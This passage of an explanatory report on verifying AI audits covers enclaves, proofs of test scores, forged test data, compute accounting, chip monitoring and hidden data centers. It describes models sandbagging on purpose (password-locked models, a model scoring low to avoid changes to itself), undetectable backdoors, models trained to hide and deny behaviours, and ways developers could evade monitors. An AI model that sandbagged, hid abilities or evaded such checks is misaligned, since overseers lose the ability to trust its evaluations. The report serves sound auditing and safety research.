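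Moving the machine to the auditor's office doesn't solve the problem, because the developer would then have to trust the auditor. The auditor, or a thief who broke in, could try to extract the weights, and a dishonest auditor could forge a bad score.

### Whom to trust instead

One answer is a neutral host, like the jointly trusted cluster that Shavit proposes. Both the auditor and the developer must then trust whoever runs the site. Large cloud companies have the necessary skills, but several also develop AI. Amazon designs the prototype's enclave hardware, runs the data centers and sells its own models, so this set-up would be a poor choice for auditing Amazon.

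The auditor also has to know that the chip is at the neutral site. Chuang and colleagues describe two checks that some enclave users are adopting. One verifies the chip's location, and the other accepts only chips on a list of those known to be in secure places, which someone has to keep honestly. Ansari describes a way to check location by timing a chip's replies to servers at known places, since no signal travels faster than light. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometers of the server. That might rule out another country, but it can't distinguish a secure data center from the developer's laboratory across town. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, so this check also fails if the developer has extracted the key.

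Tamper-evident enclosures let the machine stay with the developer. The auditor seals it, and inspectors must return later to check the seals for damage. This shifts trust to the maker of the seals and to the inspectors. Seals also protect the score better than they protect secret test questions, because an auditor who learns of a broken seal can withdraw an earlier result but can't undo any leak of the questions.

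Brundage and colleagues' strictest audits include destroying a sample of chips to look for tampering. If a developer has altered 10 of its 1,000 chips, an auditor who takes apart 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the developer has altered only one, the chance is 5%, which matters because an enclave audit may need only one machine. Inspection also can't detect later tampering, so the auditor has to trust whoever guards the remaining chips, as well as the laboratory that does the inspection.

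The most ambitious response is to build dedicated chips, such as the proposed FlexHEG devices, which put a separate monitoring processor in a tamper-resistant case. Ansari notes that strong physical security could take several years to achieve. The designers of FlexHEG recommend open-source circuits that anyone can examine, but the auditor would still have to trust one of a small number of advanced chip factories to follow the design, and trust the people who handled the chip on its way to the machine.

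All of these replies require trust in the chip maker. A dishonest maker, or a government that could compel one, might use the maker's keys to sign false statements without touching the machine. That risk is probably acceptable to an American auditor examining an American company, but Chinese inspectors checking compliance with a treaty would have good reason to reject a guarantee from Nvidia or Intel.

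Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on enclaves from several makers. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. If the auditor accepts a score only when all three agree, the chance that all three are compromised and a false score gets through is about 0.01%. But each enclave holds the weights and the questions, so the chance that at least one leaks them rises from 5% with one enclave to about 14% with three. This suits an auditor who cares mainly about whether the score is true, but not a developer who fears theft.

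The cryptography inside the chips is another weakness. Ansari notes some of it is fixed in the hardware, so the owner has to replace the chip if an algorithm becomes unsafe. This seemed like a distant problem until the discoveries of December 2026. The prototype's key exchange also relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that Valsorda suspects may be broken. Schnabl and colleagues say a real system could use post-quantum methods instead.

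An auditor could also combine an enclave with a zero-knowledge proof. If the enclave produced a proof for the score, or for a random sample of the answers, a developer who had compromised the chip would learn the questions but still couldn't prove a false answer. This would take much more computation than an enclave alone, and none of these trials included it, but it would suit a claim that a developer had strong reasons to fake. For an ordinary commercial audit, an enclave in a data center that neither side controls is probably enough.

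## From a proved test result to the model's behaviour in use

Suppose a developer has proved that its committed model scores 5% on a test of dangerous knowledge. To conclude that the model is safe to release, an auditor still has to assume that it would score as low on other questions, that a low score means the model poses little danger, and that the model behaves the same way with customers as it did with the auditor. A proof about the computation supports none of these assumptions, and a dishonest developer can exploit each of them.

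### From the test data to other data

In 2025, *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification* showed that a certificate for a fixed set of test data can be worthless for other data of the same kind. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account, including a model that was over 99% accurate on the audit data but under 30% accurate on fresh samples from the same population. An insurer could use such a model to pass an accuracy audit and then save money by wrongly refusing most customers' claims. In fairness audits, the gap between groups was close to 0 on the audit data but close to 1, the maximum, on other data.

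The cryptography worked as designed, but the audits wrongly assumed that a developer who knew the test data could not fit its model to that data. Adding a proof of training would not help, because the model was honestly trained on the committed data. In the forgeries that Suliman and colleagues tested, by contrast, a developer lists data it never used. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the test data did not reveal the problem either.

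Most of these experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. But the weakness is in the audit procedure, so it probably applies to language models too. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found three vulnerable. Three more would be vulnerable if the auditor used public test data, as the schemes' designers suggest. The other three were not vulnerable, but they too certify only the data they check.

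Luck and colleagues therefore propose a stronger definition of soundness. A model should pass only if it has the required property across the whole population that the test data come from, within a small, stated margin. To achieve this, the developer commits to its model before the auditor draws the test data, as in zkLLMPoT, and the auditor draws enough data to judge the population. If the rule allows an error rate of *t*, the auditor passes any model whose measured error is at most *t* + *δ*, and can then conclude that the true error is at most *t* + 2*δ*. With *n* questions, the chance of wrongly failing a good model, or of passing one outside that margin, is at most

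2e^(−2*nδ*²)

With 10,000 questions and a *δ* of 0.02, this probability is below 0.1%. If the limit is 5%, the auditor passes a model with a measured error of up to 7% and can rule out a true error above 9%. With 40,000 questions, those figures fall to 6% and 7%. At the zkLLM prices worked out earlier, proving 10,000 answers from a model with 7 billion weights would cost about $11,000. When errors are rare, the formula overstates how many questions are needed. A standard approximation suggests that even 1,000 questions could rule out a true error above about 10%.

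The auditor has to draw questions from the population that the model will serve, and needs new ones for each audit unless an enclave or another method keeps them hidden from the developer. Even then, the guarantee covers only the model's average performance. If a model gives a disastrous answer to one question in a million, a test of 10,000 random questions has about a 1% chance of including one.

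Fresh test questions don't help with properties that no test set measures, such as differential privacy. A developer can prove that it added the right noise during training, but the guarantee also depends on assumptions about training records that the developer supplies. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, but leave an efficient and provably secure version to future work.

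### From the score to the danger

Even perfect verification that a developer follows a rule doesn't show that the rule is the right one. Baker and colleagues focus on verifying compliance and leave the choice of rules to others. They concede that a limit on training compute or a benchmark score "may not fully capture policy goals" such as preventing harmful capabilities.

A compute limit is useful only while dangerous models need more compute than it allows. If better algorithms halved the compute needed each year (a made-up rate), in three years a developer within the limit could train a model that would take eight times as much compute today. Baker and colleagues doubt that rules can hold back any particular capability indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before others can build similar ones. Their methods cover only work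 that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that a leading model may be dangerous even when it runs on far fewer.

A test score can also be misleading. A model might fail an exam on textbook virology but still be good at working out why an experiment went wrong, which could matter more to someone trying to make a weapon. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with too little time or information may also overestimate a model's dangers.

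An adversarial developer widens the gap between a proved test result and the model's behaviour in use. Once a rule names a particular test, the developer can remove only the knowledge that the test covers. An auditor who follows up on odd answers is harder to satisfy this way, but follow-up questions are harder to combine with a zero-knowledge proof, which requires both sides to fix the scoring in advance. Where nobody can target the danger precisely, Baker and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds and regular reviews. It would also make sense for the rule to treat a proved score as one piece of evidence among several.

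### Models that underperform on purpose

Even a well-chosen test on fresh questions measures only what the model does during the test, and a model may hide what it can do, which is called *sandbagging*. For example, a developer can train a model to do badly on dangerous questions unless the prompt contains a password. The low score is genuine, and ordinary customers may never see the hidden ability, but anyone with the password can use it. Researchers use such "password-locked" models to practice detecting sandbagging.

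Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind trial at Britain's AI Security Institute with FAR.AI, a research group, and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not but had odd, harmless behaviours. The other team, playing the auditor, had the weights but could not at first train the models. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged the three that did not sandbag. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

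Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, which made it a poor test for sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can fine-tune every model and use the higher score, without having to prove that anyone cheated.

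The auditor needs correct answers to the right kind of question, since training on other tasks did not work. The auditor can instead alter the model's internal activity directly. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) did this with eleven password-locked models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* and recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. Taylor and colleagues' trial also involved only one team of auditors and tests with clear right answers, so it gives no reliable success rate for a real audit.

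### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) are impossible to detect in practice. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the model approves it, and the model looks normal to anyone without the key.

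The theorem covers any model when the auditor has black-box access. If secure digital signatures exist, an auditor with limited computing power cannot find any input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even by querying both. The cryptographic weaknesses reported in December 2026 don't help the auditor, because the developer can use any signature scheme that remains secure.

When the auditor has all the weights and training data, the theorem covers only two simple types of network, one built on random features and one with a single hidden layer. The developer uses the agreed data and training method but tampers with the random numbers. The proof for the first type assumes that nobody can efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, and the proof for the second assumes that nobody can efficiently find a hidden cluster in a large random graph.

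Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to a restricted class of deep networks, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell a backdoored model from a clean one. They also report that outsiders without the key could manipulate the model in one of the 2022 constructions at least as effectively as someone with it, a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Other researchers have covered some language models, but with methods that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. The theorems therefore rule out a test that finds every backdoor, but they do not show that a backdoor in today's leading models would escape an auditor who had the weights.

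More encouragingly, Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if someone plants a backdoor only by mislabeling training examples, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct the trigger rule from as many labeled examples as the attacker used. This helps most against an outsider who has tampered with an honest developer's data. An adversarial developer can also tamper with the random numbers or the weights, which the proof doesn't cover, and has no reason to give the auditor examples of the trigger.

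An auditor might try to disable a backdoor without finding it. The 2022 paper considers adding random noise to each input, which works only if the auditor knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are. More training may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) present a method for removing backdoors without detecting them. They prove that it works when the correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical rules, such as a linear formula, but nobody knows such a rule for answering questions about biology.

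### Access to the weights and the training history

Fresh secret questions prevent a developer from fitting its model to the test, but they will almost certainly not contain a random 20-character trigger. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors should be able to do more than question the model. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would affect the answer most, alter the model's internal activity, and fine-tune the model to reveal suppressed abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the code, the data and the developer's own test results. To prevent leaks, auditors could work at the developer's offices, or through an interface that runs their procedures without letting them copy the weights.

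The evidence since then supports fine-tuning more strongly than reading a model's internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and to deny it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with its best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts. Tools that used the models' internals helped with some models but never matched that rate. The experiment did not include fine-tuning, and many of the behaviors appear in ordinary conversation, which favors black-box tools. Detectors that read a model's internals have also transferred poorly from one kind of deception to another, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions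 on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

Few outside auditors can try any of this on a leading company's model. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that such auditors often had only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A verified training history would block the 2022 backdoors that depend on tampered random numbers, provided the auditor supplies those numbers or helps generate them. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works best when the customer specifies the training method and the company only provides the computing. An AI developer chooses its own method and data, so it could include password-locking examples in the data and then prove that it trained on them correctly. If it used a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor would not see those examples.

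### Deceptive developers and deceptive models

A model might also sandbag without anyone training it to. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test for this. Researchers tell a model that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to changes that stop it from helping users. They then give it a harmless test, say it measures a dangerous capability, and check whether the model scores lower than usual. Sandbagging is harder to spot on a real test of dangerous capabilities because researchers may not know how well the model could have done.

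Taylor and colleagues say their trial represents the case of a malicious developer. A model that decides on its own to sandbag might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal the plan, or harder, because it could adapt to the auditor's methods. The table compares how the main safeguards work when the developer is deceptive and when only the model is.

| Safeguard | Deceptive developer | Deceptive model, honest developer |
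| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment to the weights | Prevents an unnoticed swap | No help, since the same weights can behave differently |
| Proof or attestation of the score | Prevents a false score | No help, since the low score is real |
| Fresh secret questions | Prevent fitting to the test | Help only if the model can't tell that it is a test |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Restored hidden abilities in trials, but may not remove a backdoor | Promising, but less certain if the model resists |
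| Reading the model's internals | Sometimes helps | Sometimes helps |
| Verified training history | Exposes undeclared steps, but not the purpose of declared data | Little help, since honest training can produce such a model |

Fine-tuning is the most promising safeguard against sandbagging in both cases, but a deceptive developer could supply a different model or misreport the result. An auditor could prevent this by fine-tuning the committed model inside an enclave at a neutral site and having the enclave sign the scores from before and after fine-tuning. This is already practical for small models. It would give a much better estimate of what the model can do than a proved score alone, though it could still miss a backdoor.

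## Finding undeclared models and training runs

An auditor can use a proof, a replay or a fine-tuning test only on a model that the developer has presented. More cryptography would not help the auditor establish that no other model exists, because a proof about one computation provides no information about what other machines were doing.

A finished model is a file that fits on a few disks, so there is little point in searching for it directly. The auditor can instead track something every large training run needs. Baker and colleagues choose AI chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space. If the auditor can account for what nearly all the chips were doing, too few are left for a large secret run.

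### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues wrote about treaties, but the same reasoning works for a company. They divide the task of checking large-scale work (thousands of chips for months) into four claims:

1. The declared work is what the developer says it was.
2. The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
3. Known data centers did no other large-scale work.
4. No large hidden data centers exist, and no large collections of chips scattered over many sites.

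Replay checks, cryptographic proofs and enclave attestation help with claims 1 and 2. Claims 3 and 4 are about what the developer left out.

If all four claims are true, no large-scale work broke the rules. But a developer needs to get only one false claim past the auditor, and will pick the one that is hardest to check. If an auditor has a 90% chance of exposing a lie about any of claims 1 to 3 but only a 20% chance for claim 4, a well-informed developer will build a hidden site, and the audit will have only about a 20% chance of exposing it. A developer could also split a forbidden run between a known site and a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each claim at, say, half the overall limit.

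### What a small error can hide

For claim 3, the auditor can use *compute accounting*, which means estimating how much computing a data center did and subtracting the declared work. The estimate will never be exact. If a developer has 10,000 chips and the auditor can measure their use to within 5%, the developer could put 500 chips on a secret project without exceeding the margin of error.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. Over 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, the 500 chips would perform

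500 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The secret run would reach only 16% of that threshold, and the 500 chips would need about 19 months to reach all of it, so a 5% error is tolerable for this threshold and this cluster.

A 5% error becomes less tolerable as clusters grow. In a cluster of about 64,000 chips, it could hide a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days, and Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. Even a run of 1.6 × 10^24 operations is about five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, by Shavit's figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists eight proposals for international agreements, the strictest of which would prohibit training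 above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle be used to check all four claims, so the audit can still work if one layer fails.

| Layer | What the auditor measures | Whom or what the auditor must trust | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
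| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | The chip's designer, factory and built-in software | Features that withstand the chip's owner, and software that recognizes disguised models and data |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips or servers | The makers of the taps and the seals on them | Fast enough taps, and a way to work out from the data what the cluster did |
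| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals | The sensors, their seals and a separate cluster for rerunning work | An accurate way to turn readings into operations |
| Whistleblowers | What staff choose to report | Staff who know of a violation and will speak up | A protected channel that the developer agrees to |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions and slips | The interviewers' judgment | Reliable ways to detect lies, which Baker and colleagues advise against developing |
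| National intelligence | Reports from spies, intercepted messages and hacked systems | The agency that collected the evidence | A way for other countries to check it |

### Chips that record their own work

Shavit's 2023 scheme shows how chips could help expose an undeclared run.

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses its work, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory, and stores a hash of the copy.
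2. The developer keeps a record of every training run and must say which run each hash came from.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. A replay check tests whether the developer's record would really have produced those weights.

Auditors can look for undeclared training runs by having chips pause at random times to record a hash of the weights they hold. A secret run leaves hashes that match no declared run. If the pauses were predictable, the developer could load harmless weights just before each one.

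The inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a secret run uses a share *h* of the chips, and each of those chips has a chance *g* of having stored a relevant hash, then *s* inspections all miss the run with probability

(1 − *hg*)^*s*

Shavit assumes one copy every ten days on average, so *g* is about 95% after 30 days. If the secret run uses 500 of 10,000 chips, inspecting 48 chips gives a 90% chance of finding it. Sampling could therefore catch a run that a 5% measurement error would hide. If the run used only ten chips, inspectors would need to examine about 2,400 for the same chance of finding it.

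A hash from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that use at least twice the permitted compute, so the auditor may want to set the limit lower than the level it is worried about.

Shavit estimated that monitoring the whole world this way would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Each inspector would check 1,000 chips a year, and together they could detect any run of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips.

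Trustworthy chips are hard to get. Many older ones lack the necessary security features. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and the built-in software can't reliably distinguish this work from training, so Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring. The exempt chips would be an obvious place to hide a training run. The scheme also assumes that tampering usually leaves visible damage, an assumption that needs retesting now that Chuang and colleagues have extracted signing keys from current server chips.

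Chip makers' record so far is not reassuring. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. A flaw in the hardware itself may be impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Network taps and FlexHEG

Separate devices avoid some of this trouble because their makers can design them for security alone and add them to existing machines. One such device, a network tap, would record a random sample of the data that chips constantly exchange while training a model together. The auditor could then check whether the sample fits the declared work.

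The amount of data is a serious obstacle. Servers exchange about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Chips inside a server exchange data about ten times faster, over proprietary connections that manufacturers would have to redesign to allow taps. Taps between servers are easier to build but miss whatever happens inside each server. If the developer encrypts the traffic, it has to share the keys with a machine that both it and the auditor trust. Nobody yet has a complete method for showing from samples of this traffic that a cluster did only the declared work.

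*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes what the FlexHEG devices mentioned earlier could do. Each device would contain one or more AI chips sealed in with a "guarantee processor" that handles everything going in or out. The processor could count operations, record the code that ran, and sign statements about both. Thousands of devices could combine their statements into one, such as "this model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train", without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its signing keys and could also destroy the chip.

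FlexHEG could enforce rules as well as check them. For example, the device could stop a training run at a set limit, or stop working unless its owner installed an approved software update every three months. The update requirement would help with claim 4, because chips in a hidden data center would soon become useless without the updates.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. Ansari cites estimates that metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chips down. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, a small fraction of the cost of one large training run.

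### Measuring chips from outside

Sensors are simpler than taps, but their readings are harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways of using them for compute accounting.

The auditor can measure how long the chips were active and compare this with the time the declared work should have taken. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 5.6 million chip-hours if the chips achieve 50% of their rated speed, which is common in training, but 6.9 million if they achieve 40%. A developer that achieved 50% and claimed 40% would have about 1.4 million chip-hours to spare, enough for a secret run of 2.5 × 10^24 operations. An honest developer with slow software would report the same figures. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor assume efficient software and help honest developers reach that standard.

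When a developer rents its chips, the auditor may not need sensors for this comparison. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record customers' chip-hours for billing, which gives the auditor a figure that the developer didn't produce. These records don't cover chips the developer owns, and they are less independent when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm.

An auditor can also work out the number of operations from the power the chips used. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work an auditor could not rule out even with a perfectly trustworthy power meter. They measured Nvidia A100 chips and expressed the hidden work as a share of what the chips could do at full rated speed. The last column applies those shares to the cluster of 10,000 H100s, assuming the shares are the same for the newer chip.

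| Case | Hidden work the meter can't rule out | Operations in 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power meter, theoretical worst case | 116% | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Power meter, a schedule the researchers constructed | At least 41% | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Power meter with the strictest extra checks | 5.9% | 4.6 × 10^24 |

The share can exceed 100% because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than others. Power is a poor guide because the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the kind of work. Some of the hidden operations would be of little use for training, so these figures overstate the size of a secret model. Even so, an error of about 5% seems close to the best an auditor could achieve. The strictest case also requires the auditor to rerun the declared work under known conditions. Every case assumes that a separate check has shown the declared work took place.

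The auditor can also look at how power use changes over time. In the model from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), training makes a data center's power use pulse regularly, while answering customers' questions does not. The auditor could miss the pulse if the power network suppresses its frequency. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead uses measurements of the current supplied to a single chip, an Nvidia H200, including some taken while training was hidden in declared work for customers.

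The main worry with such methods is that operators may disguise training as other work. Ansari reports that software using readings such as power, network traffic and chip activity identified training with 95% accuracy where operators cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Kimpson and colleagues cite a later study in which disguise made such software less accurate. Ansari also found no published figures for how often power monitoring raises false alarms. If the auditor ran the test daily, even a 1% rate would produce three or four false alarms a year at every site, so these methods are better for deciding where to look more closely than for accusing anyone.

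Another approach is to send a chip unpredictable tasks and time its responses, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues do in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). If a supposedly idle chip responds late, it may be busy with something else. The tasks include puzzles that need many parallel guesses, calculations that extra processors can't speed up, and large matrix multiplications like those in AI training. Another test checks whether certain data are in the chip's own memory or somewhere slower.

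This method doesn't rely on the chip's own reports, which the owner might falsify, but the owner still controls the machine that runs the tasks. The tasks also take power and time away from paying work. Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs. An auditor could use them to choose which chips to inspect.

### People who know

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in developers' own papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists leave out many others who might notice an undeclared project, such as builders, electricians, suppliers and accountants.

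Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it and when they are less loyal to the developer. Suppose 287 people know, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 94%. If only ten people know, that chance falls to about 10%. If the developer picks ten people who each have a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance is about 1%. The individual reporting chances are made up, but the example shows why a developer would try to keep the group small and loyal.

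Baker and colleagues describe a whistleblower program intended to make this harder. The developer regularly sends relevant staff to an office the auditor controls. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so the developer can't tell who reported something. On a supervised computer, each employee privately reads the developer's claims about their own work and says whether the claims are true. An engineer who doesn't know about any secret project might still notice that the declared figures leave out a cluster she worked on in March.

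Rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. To discourage false accusations, a similar program for AI could pay only when other evidence confirms the report.

Interviews can also reveal a violation by accident, because a group of people has to tell the same false story consistently. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

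National intelligence agencies don't need the developer's cooperation to look for undeclared models and training runs, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. But an agency may refuse to show its sources, so a country without strong intelligence services has to trust the agency's claims. An ordinary commercial auditor would rarely have such help.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews, as feasible in less than a year. These sources also strengthen technical checks, because a developer who wants to tamper with chips or sensors needs people to do it, and any of them might report it.

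Still, people can keep secrets for a long time. Volkswagen's cheating came to light through road measurements, not its staff. AI agents are also taking over more of the engineering work, so a secret project may need fewer people. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, such as managers and those who build and maintain data centers. An auditor should treat a whistleblower's report as a strong reason to investigate, but not treat silence as good evidence that nothing is wrong.

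### Hidden data centers

Chip records, taps and sensors cover only the places where somebody has installed them. To find hidden sites, the auditor has to look for buildings, power use or missing chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that a data center with the capacity of 10,000 H100s is mostly detectable if its owner doesn't try to hide it. Such a data center uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A data center with 1,000 H100s has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. One satellite-image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

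Deliberate concealment makes the search much harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Even 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is three times the European threshold and 20 times what a 5% error could hide in a known cluster of the same size. Claim 4 therefore looks like the weakest point if a government is determined to cheat.

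Such a site would be harder to hide, because the company has to buy the chips from someone. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the AI industry, have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

New chips are easier to track. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one at the factory and later visit a random sample to confirm that they are where their owners say. Baker and colleagues call this verifying the chain of custody. It would be less intrusive than monitoring what every chip does. A registry of new chips would also become more useful as older, unregistered chips wear out.

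### Who watches, and who can switch off the chips

Every layer gives somebody access to information they could misuse. A network tap can copy a model's weights or customers' data. Even a sensor outside the chip may reveal secrets, and Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic signals. An engineer who visits the auditor's office could reveal a valuable training method while reporting wrongdoing.

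Baker and colleagues propose that both sides approve a single, simple, public design for taps and sensors. The developer could scan the devices and take some apart to look for hidden functions, and could limit how much data leaves the building. Sensitive records would stay on machines that both sides guard, and those machines would output little more than a verdict. Whistleblowers and interviewers would keep to an agreed list of topics. These limits also restrict what the auditor can discover, since an unexpected problem may fall outside the agreed topics.

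Devices that can switch off chips raise a larger problem, because whoever controls them could shut down a competitor or a rival country's AI industry. Petrie and colleagues describe arrangements in which the holder of the power to change the rules ranges from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A quorum would prevent one government from acting alone, but a majority could still turn against the rest. If chips need an approved update every three months, the group could stop the chips by withholding the update.

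Baker and colleagues recommend monitoring only very large amounts of computing, which leaves out personal computers and small research projects. When the evidence is ambiguous, the auditor would begin with questions and a focused investigation, and ask for a temporary shutdown only if those fail. They also describe a licensing system in which the auditor sees every license a chip receives but can't refuse one. That seems the better choice for auditing a company, because the auditor needs to know what the chips did but doesn't need the power to stop them.

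## Laws, contracts and payment

A developer that can choose its auditor, limit what the auditor examines and edit the report may not need to defeat any of these methods. Laws and contracts determine whether it has those powers and what happens if it refuses access or lies.

### Who chooses and pays

Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors, who may fear losing a client if they find too much. Enron, an American energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be false, and both firms collapsed. The Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI laws, uses the case in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* to show how much an auditor has to lose, but having that much to lose did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

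Congress tightened the rules on company audits in 2002. Companies listed on American stock markets still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors has to hire the auditors, a separate board inspects their work, and company officers break the law if they deliberately mislead an auditor.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence about payment. Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the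 limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much payment alone mattered. Inspectors can also recheck a chimney's smoke much more easily than they could recheck how dangerous an AI model is.

### What a refusal should mean

Brundage and colleagues recommend holding an unjustified refusal against the developer, which lawyers call drawing an *adverse inference*. In court, for example, a judge may let a jury assume that documents a company deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case.

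Financial auditors follow a milder version. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, if managers keep an auditor from seeing some of the evidence, the auditor first asks them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, and the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns or states that it can't give an opinion, without saying that the accounts are false. This still hurts the company, because the American stock market regulator generally won't accept accounts if the company restricted the audit. By contrast, an AI developer can usually release its model even if an auditor says it couldn't judge the risk.

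A refusal is stronger evidence that a developer is hiding something when honest developers rarely refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of developers are hiding something serious, and 60% of those refuse a certain request. If 10% of honest developers also refuse, to protect trade secrets, there is a 40% chance that a developer that refuses is hiding something serious. If only 1% of honest developers refuse, the chance is 87%. This suggests another use for enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. If they let a developer answer a question without exposing its secrets, the developer loses its best excuse for refusing, so a refusal becomes stronger evidence against it.

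Punishing refusals also makes lying more attractive, since a developer with something to hide may hand over false records instead. Adverse inference therefore works only if there is some way to detect false statements and a penalty for making them.

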